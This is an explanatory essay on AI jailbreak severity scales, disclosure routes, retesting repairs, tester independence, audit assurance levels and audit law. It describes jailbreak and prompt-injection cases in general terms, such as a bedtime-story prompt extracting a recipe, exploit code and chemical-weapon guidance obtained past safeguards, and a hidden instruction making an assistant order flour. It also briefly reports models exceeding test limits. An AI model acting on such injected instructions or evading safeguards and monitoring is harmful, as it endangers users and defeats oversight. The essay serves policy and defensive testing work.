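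Adding up the scores means high ones can offset a low one. A popular prompt that gives novices slight help with many tasks could outrank a secret prompt that gives experts dangerous help with one task. The option to raise a rating is meant for cases like the second, but it relies on the grader's judgement.

A jailbreak's discoverability score can also change overnight, from zero while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential to the full score once somebody posts it online. A developer that prepares only for the lower rating may have no repair ready after a leak, so it should also calculate the rating the jailbreak would have then.

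The rule against lowering a rating offers little protection if the developer chooses the scores that go into it. A developer can decide the outcome by scoring the capability gain as zero, and it has an incentive to do so because a severe jailbreak makes its product look bad. A fairer process would let someone outside the company set that score, or at least appeal it.

The scale covers only cyber misuse, so it can't rate a jailbreak that yields instructions for making a pathogen. It also doesn't account for where the model is used. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in an AI agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The bakery would have to adjust the rating for this itself, and Resilient Cyber expects most organisations not to bother, just as most didn't with CVSS.

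Other scales measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score used by a bug-bounty programme for AI:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *S* + 0.3 × *F*)

Here *V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* the share of models, *S* the share of subjects the technique works on and *F* the average fidelity of the answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects and has a fidelity of 80% scores 6.95. The formula doesn't measure whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. A prompt that made every model explain textbook hacking exercises perfectly would score at least 7 on 0DIN's scale but CJS-0 on Anthropic's.

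The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, has since released a framework meant for the whole industry. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's. The forum's framework scores capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3, and the capability gain score limits how much the other three can change the result. This partly solves the problem with adding scores together. The forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it before then.

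If the developers ran a common scale, they would still be grading one another's products. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance and is developing its own scoring system for AI. The article's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. He compares leaving the scale with the forum to letting software vendors control the scores for their own flaws, which is a fair objection despite his involvement.

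### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The first major dispute over a jailbreak's severity came before any of these companies had agreed on a scale. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, which was built on the same model but had fewer safeguards, only for selected Glasswing partners.

On 12 June the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it complied by suspending both for everyone. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that the company disagreed with the government and described the problem as only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

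The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and says that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it names, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code.

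Anthropic also argued that the technique had only unlocked requests in Fable 5's "safety margin", which its classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. At the bakery, a cautious filter might block every question about biscuits to protect one recipe. A customer who got the assistant to discuss oven temperatures for biscuits would have bypassed the filter without learning anything secret.

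The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day with its new classifier. But the classifier rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak that the government had treated as a threat to national security would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale. Anthropic published the scale after the dispute, and its first axis matches the company's main argument against the order. This is another reason for someone else to own the scale, though it doesn't make the axis wrong.

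Anthropic's comparison may also have been narrower than the government's concern. The tests showed that what Amazon's researchers had obtained was available elsewhere, but not what a skilled attacker could have obtained by developing the technique for another month. A method that gets past a filter for a routine task may be a step towards getting past it for a dangerous one.

With an agreed scale, both sides would have had to identify which score they disagreed about, but the government still wouldn't have had a rule for what to do at each level. Anthropic has promised to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, but neither its draft nor the law sets a CJS level at which a government should withdraw a product. A buyer such as the bakery would want that level in writing, since it could lose its assistant for 19 days through no fault of its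 own.

### Reporting a jailbreak to its developer

Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether Amazon's researchers told it about the jailbreak before the government heard of it. Under coordinated disclosure, a long-standing practice for software flaws, the finder first reports the flaw privately to the company responsible and agrees to keep quiet for a limited time, often a few months. The company repairs the flaw, and the finder then publishes. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center, which has taken reports since 1988, can contact them all and arrange a common publication date.

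Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that jailbreak finders have nothing comparable. Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave heads FAR.AI. Both have reported jailbreaks themselves, so they know the problem at first hand but also have an interest in better terms for people like them. They describe these routes as of August 2026:

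| Developer | Route for reporting a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber misuse of Fable 5 | Open programme on HackerOne | Unpaid; no confidentiality agreement; finders can publish after agreeing the timing and can tell other affected companies |
| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | Finders may not disclose even repaired jailbreaks without consent |
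| OpenAI, the same weapons | Bounty for accepted applicants | A confidentiality agreement covers prompts, answers and findings |
| Google | "Thumbs-down" button or legal complaint form | No guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | None stated |
| Meta | None; its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks | – |

A feedback button under an answer may be enough to report a rude reply, but it gives users no way to explain a jailbreak method. An email address is better only if somebody reads the messages. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

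Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may not reply to reports because they fear lawsuits, since a record of a reported danger could later help a victim prove negligence. Legal scholars have warned of this incentive, but an unanswered email isn't enough to establish that a particular company was avoiding liability, because its safety team could also have been overworked.

A company needs time to repair a jailbreak before criminals learn of it, but a confidentiality agreement without an end date also hides the jailbreak after the repair. It may also stop the finder from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Some finders therefore refuse to join these programmes, and many publish their jailbreaks on the social network X.

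Researchers can also be penalized just for looking for flaws. Developers' usage policies forbid attempts to obtain harmful answers, and the legal protection companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Someone who finds a jailbreak at the bakery could lose their account before they can report it.

Even with better channels, jailbreaks would still differ from most software flaws. Publishing a software flaw after the repair helps users because they learn that they need to install the update. Users of a hosted AI product have nothing to install, and the published method may still work with small changes because developers can't patch jailbreaks completely. This weakens the case for publishing exact prompts, which only developers and trusted testers need. Buyers and governments need a general account of what failed, how serious it was and how long the repair took, so the case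 for publishing that is stronger.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly propose confidentiality agreements that would cover harmful answers and full prompts but let finders describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Finders could also inform governments and other affected developers. Developers would accept reports all year, publish their grading rules and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.

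One longer-term proposal is for an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer at once and publish statistics on repair times. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

A clearinghouse would remove much of the conflict of interest in grading, and the finder would need to send only one report. But the clearinghouse would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. It should therefore store as few complete prompts as it can and delete them when developers no longer need them.

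Google says that fixing jailbreaks needs "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it doesn't consider disclosure programmes the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Even if Google is right about fixes, a developer that knows about a jailbreak can still watch for the method and close the accounts of people who use it.

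### Has the developer repaired the weakness?

Suppose the bakery's testers extract a recipe by asking for a bedtime story, and the supplier then says it has fixed the problem. Repeating the original request would show only whether that request still works.

The testers should prepare the retest before the repair. They write 100 variants of the method, with different stories, recipes and languages, and run them on the unrepaired assistant. Suppose 60 succeed. The 40 that fail can't be used in the retest, because their failing again wouldn't show that the repair worked. The testers send 20 of the working variants to the supplier and keep the other 40 working variants secret. They also write 100 requests for ordinary bedtime stories.

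After the repair, the results might look like one of these three columns:

| Test | One example blocked | Method blocked | Filter too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack, successes in 50 tries | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Variants the supplier saw, successes out of 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret variants, successes out of 40 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless stories refused, out of 100 | 2 | 3 | 88 |

All three repairs pass the first test, and nearly all attacks in the second test also fail. It takes the secret variants to show that the first repair left the method working, and the harmless requests to show that the third made the assistant useless for parents. If the secret variants were a random sample of possible variants, a repair that blocked all 40 could still plausibly let up to about 7% of possible variants through.

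Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies to "the specific technique described in the Amazon report". Without knowing how varied the test attempts were, readers can't tell whether the result belongs in the first column or the second. The extra false alarms suggest the repair also has some of the problem described in the third column.

The testers should then attack the repaired assistant again with their original budget, and not only with bedtime stories. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the UK institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A retest of such a product should record how long the next jailbreak takes. With equally skilled testers and the same access, 40 hours would be a real improvement, while 20 minutes would mean the developer had blocked one method but hardly delayed the attacker.

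A later update can undo a repair. Anthropic says it will keep adjusting its new classifier to reduce false alarms, and any adjustment that lets more harmless requests through may also let an old jailbreak through. The bakery's testers should therefore keep their secret variants and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the filter.

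## Who should run the tests, and how independent must they be?

The bakery could trust its retest because the supplier never saw the 40 secret variants. The supplier's own staff might have run an equally good test, but the bakery would have had to take their word for the result.

How independent the testers must be depends on what the test is for. A developer that wants to find and fix weaknesses needs skilled attackers who know the product, and its own employees are often the best choice. If it wants customers or a government to believe that its safeguards work, it needs testers who can publish unfavorable results.

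### Five kinds of tester

| Tester | Access | Skill | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Everything | Knows the product best, but may share its designers' blind spots | None | The employer decides |
| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract allows | The developer can hire specialists | Weak if the firm wants more work | Usually set by the contract |
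| Government institute | Often deep, but voluntary in Britain | High, including expertise in weapons | Doesn't need the developer's money, but depends on its cooperation | Negotiated |
| Non-profit evaluator | From ordinary accounts to an employee's laptop | High in a few areas | Depends on its funding and on continued access | From none to nearly complete |
| The public | The product on sale | Very mixed, with some unexpected talent | Complete | Complete in principle, but the tester may lose their account |

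Testers' independence depends on who chooses them, who pays them, who sets the scope, who grants access and who approves the report. They can be independent in some of these respects but not in others.

METR, for example, takes no payment for assessing the risks of AI models, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a version with the guardrails removed and let the evaluators read the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. Readers can't know whether OpenAI would have approved a post reporting a much worse result, but the approval requirement doesn't mean OpenAI removed anything.

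METR relies on developers for access, but this has not always kept it from criticizing them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, the reviewers objected to the small sample and the framing of a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence.

A government institute that doesn't depend on a developer's money may still need the developer's permission to run tests. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. An American nuclear operator can't turn away the NRC's inspectors.

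Contractors have the most obvious conflict of interest, especially if they also do other work for the developer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside the company. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. If the bakery's supplier paid a firm $50,000 for a test and $5 million a year for other services, a harsh report could cost the firm a hundred times its testing fee.

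### What an audit adds to a test

A red team reports what happened when it attacked a system. An auditor gives an opinion on whether a claim is true or a company has met its obligations, and may use a red team's results as evidence. Four features make the auditor's opinion more useful to outsiders than a test report alone.

- The criteria exist beforehand. If the bakery's supplier has promised to repeat old attacks after every filter update, the auditor checks whether it did.
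- The auditor gathers the evidence. She chooses which updates to examine from the supplier's records, and doesn't accept three examples that the supplier has picked.
- A named person signs the opinion, so the auditor's reputation depends on it.
- The auditor is liable for careless work. In established professions, she may lose her licence, and people who relied on her opinion may be able to sue.

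The last feature is the least developed in AI, because AI safety auditors have no established licence to lose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose an accreditation programme and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. They also want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

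### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurance is the confidence that an auditor's opinion gives its readers. Auditors in other industries usually offer one of two levels. Limited assurance means the auditor did a modest amount of checking and found no sign of a serious problem. Reasonable assurance means the auditor gathered enough evidence to state that the claim being audited is true in all important respects. This level is high but not a guarantee.

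Suppose the bakery's supplier claims that it closes every account after five blocked attempts:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Reads the policy, interviews the head of the abuse team and triggers the rule with five test accounts | Also draws 300 accounts at random from all those with five blocked attempts, and checks that the records are complete |
| Finding | The supplier closed all five | The supplier closed all five test accounts and all 300 in the sample |
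| Opinion | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the claim is false" | "In our opinion, the supplier closes accounts as it claims" |

Even if the five test accounts were a random sample, the result would show, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that the supplier fails to close no more than about 45% of accounts. With 300 accounts, that limit would be about 1%.

The bakery can't learn from either opinion whether the ban stops thieves, because the supplier could close every account on time while each thief opened another within minutes. A red team can test for this, but it can't check whether the supplier applies the rule to thousands of accounts the team never used, so the bakery needs both kinds of evidence.

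### Four levels for frontier AI

Brundage, who leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), wrote the proposal with contributors from more than 20 other organisations. Frontier AI means roughly the most capable systems, those no more than a year behind the best. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Main access | Duration and rough cost | What it can still miss |
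|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of the model through an ordinary interface; the ability to switch safety classifiers off; some internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and practice; hidden systems; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the system's internals; samples of training and testing logs; full safety cases; interviews with staff in several departments | At least months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
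| AAL-3, high | The internals of every model; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, with several separate audit teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

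Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels aren't feasible yet. The researchers say that with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they call both dates uncertain.

At the higher levels, the auditor examines the whole company, because a finding that is correct for one product may not hold for the others. The bakery's supplier might protect its public assistant well but give its own engineers a much less restricted version, or store the model's weights where a thief could copy them. An audit of the public assistant alone would miss both weaknesses.

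The levels are useful because they require auditors to state how much they examined. A level measures confidence in the finding, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible. Buyers could easily mistake the level for a grade of those safeguards. AAL-1 is particularly easy to oversell, since Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't count such a limited engagement as an audit.

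The costs are loose estimates from a proposal that nobody has tried in full. Some contributors also work for organisations, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, that assess AI companies. They know the work well, but their employers would benefit if more companies had to commission assessments.

### What the law requires

By December 2026, developers faced a few binding duties and several voluntary promises:

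| Source | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, and conduct and document adversarial testing | Binding since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the act |
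| Illinois SB 315 | The largest developers must have an independent audit every year | Binding; audits begin on 1 January 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" | Voluntary; signed on 29 September 2026 |
| Developers' pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI will embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Voluntary; made in September 2026 |

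The EU act requires adversarial testing of the *model*. It doesn't specify how long the testing must last or how skilled the testers must be, so developers are largely free to choose an easy test. The code of practice adds outside testers and expects them to have appropriate access, but doesn't define "appropriate".

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Its audit requirement covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of such models. To be independent, the auditor can have no financial tie to the developer except the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The Senate's version of the bill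 (Illinois General Assembly) also required the audit report to list the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor to sign it.

According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law's audit covers compliance with the part about safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they manage catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require the auditor to attack anything. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* lists what a framework must contain, including how the developer uses outsiders to test its safeguards. A developer that promises little testing and does it could therefore pass its audit, even though a competitor could fail for skipping one of the demanding tests it promised.

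Developers also choose what to remove from the published report, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must describe and justify each removal as far as those concerns allow, but DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs up to $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues estimate an AAL-2 audit costs, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Later violations cost up to $3 million each, which is at most 0.6% of revenue for any company the audit rule covers. Bad publicity may deter companies more than the fines do.

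While the bill was before the legislature, the main dispute was over who is qualified to do the audits. The Senate's Republican leader told a committee hearing that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, CNHI reported. Legislators then added qualifications, but the industry group TechNet still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The House sponsor replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet is right that the standards are missing, but the audits don't begin until 2028, which leaves some time to write them.

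California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would address the same problem by having AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and take reports of misconduct. A registry makes bad auditors easier to identify, but it doesn't require developers to hire good ones. Two members of Congress have circulated a draft that would have the federal government license the auditors of large developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

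### Evaluators inside the companies

The voluntary promises have produced results sooner than the laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers and office space in October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the terms.

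| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first tier, used by SecureBio | Material on one narrow subject | What Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's second tier | More internal information | Their findings, with redactions they can publicly question |
| Anthropic's third tier, used by METR | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Much the same as the second tier |
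| OpenAI and Apollo, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and Transluce, six weeks | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closer to the pledge. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors permanently in large banks. But bank inspectors have legal powers, and the bank can't choose them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also objects that large banks get whole teams of inspectors, and that six people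 can't audit a company of Anthropic's size. They can still investigate a few important questions properly, as long as they report which ones they didn't reach.

OpenAI's agreements fall further short. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, they can speak only to certain employees, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the one OpenAI agreed to, which covers a single large training run, though METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord. OpenAI could meet those commitments and still break Altman's pledge, which goes further.

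### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed recent AI red-teaming exercises and the research literature for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They found no settled answer to what red-teaming is, what role it could play in regulation or how it relates to the older practice in cybersecurity. They concluded that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. They accepted that companies may use it effectively in private, so they were criticising the public use of the term more than the activity. They also offered a bank of questions to guide future exercises.

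Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, go further and argue that no amount of red-teaming can support the safety guarantees that the public and regulators want. Part of their argument comes from software testing. A program that makes 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row can take more than a billion paths, so testers can only try a sample. To predict how the program will behave on the other paths, they must assume something about where its errors lie, and they can't check that assumption. The same applies to a language model's possible conversations. Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies make up for the missing guarantees with routines and announcements that make their products look secure.

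They are right about guarantees, but the same argument applies to any complicated software, including a bank's, and few people conclude that banks should stop testing theirs. A test can support a narrower claim, such as the bakery's about two testers with 50 accounts. That claim becomes misleading when the company shortens it to "our assistant is safe".

Later evidence supports both sides. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that AI companies accept that the science is far from sufficient. On the other side, Bullwinkel and colleagues described Microsoft's operations partly to answer the sceptics, and their cases include flaws in real products.

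A good way to judge an exercise is to ask whether a bad result could have delayed the release, changed the safeguards or reached the public. If not, the exercise was only for show, however skilled the attackers were. The UK institute's tests of GPT-5.6 meet this standard, because OpenAI changed its safeguards and disclosed that the institute kept finding jailbreaks. A test whose sponsor can withhold the report might still help the sponsor's engineers, but it gives outsiders no reason for confidence.

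### Protecting independent testers

Developers find it hardest to silence testers they didn't choose, but those testers have little protection if a developer closes their accounts. The Illinois law protects employees who report dangers to the authorities, but it doesn't help outside researchers.

Employees who fear for their jobs may also tell testers less. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account.

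Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours, rules that would protect good-faith researchers and auditors who follow established practices. The EU code of practice contains a version of this, in which signatories promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings if the evaluators meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately endangering the public.

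Developers have three reasonable concerns:

- Misuse. A researcher who tries to extract weapon-making instructions sends the same messages as a criminal. If people could claim protection after a ban, every criminal would claim to be a researcher.
- Secrecy. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The same information can be important for judging a model's risks.
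- Accidents. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests run by two outside partners.

None of these justifies a general ban on independent testing, but each suggests a condition. For the most dangerous subjects, testers could register before they start, so that the developer can distinguish 20 known researchers from everyone else who triggers its filters. An independent body should keep the register, because a developer that kept it could exclude its critics. Testers could agree to withhold working jailbreaks and genuine secrets, provided they can tell readers that something is missing and how the omission affects the conclusion.

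The protection also shouldn't cover harm to other people. If a registered tester's hidden instruction makes the bakery's assistant order a thousand sacks of flour, the company that supplies the model shouldn't be able to sue the tester for the attempt, but the mill that delivered the flour should still be able to claim its money.
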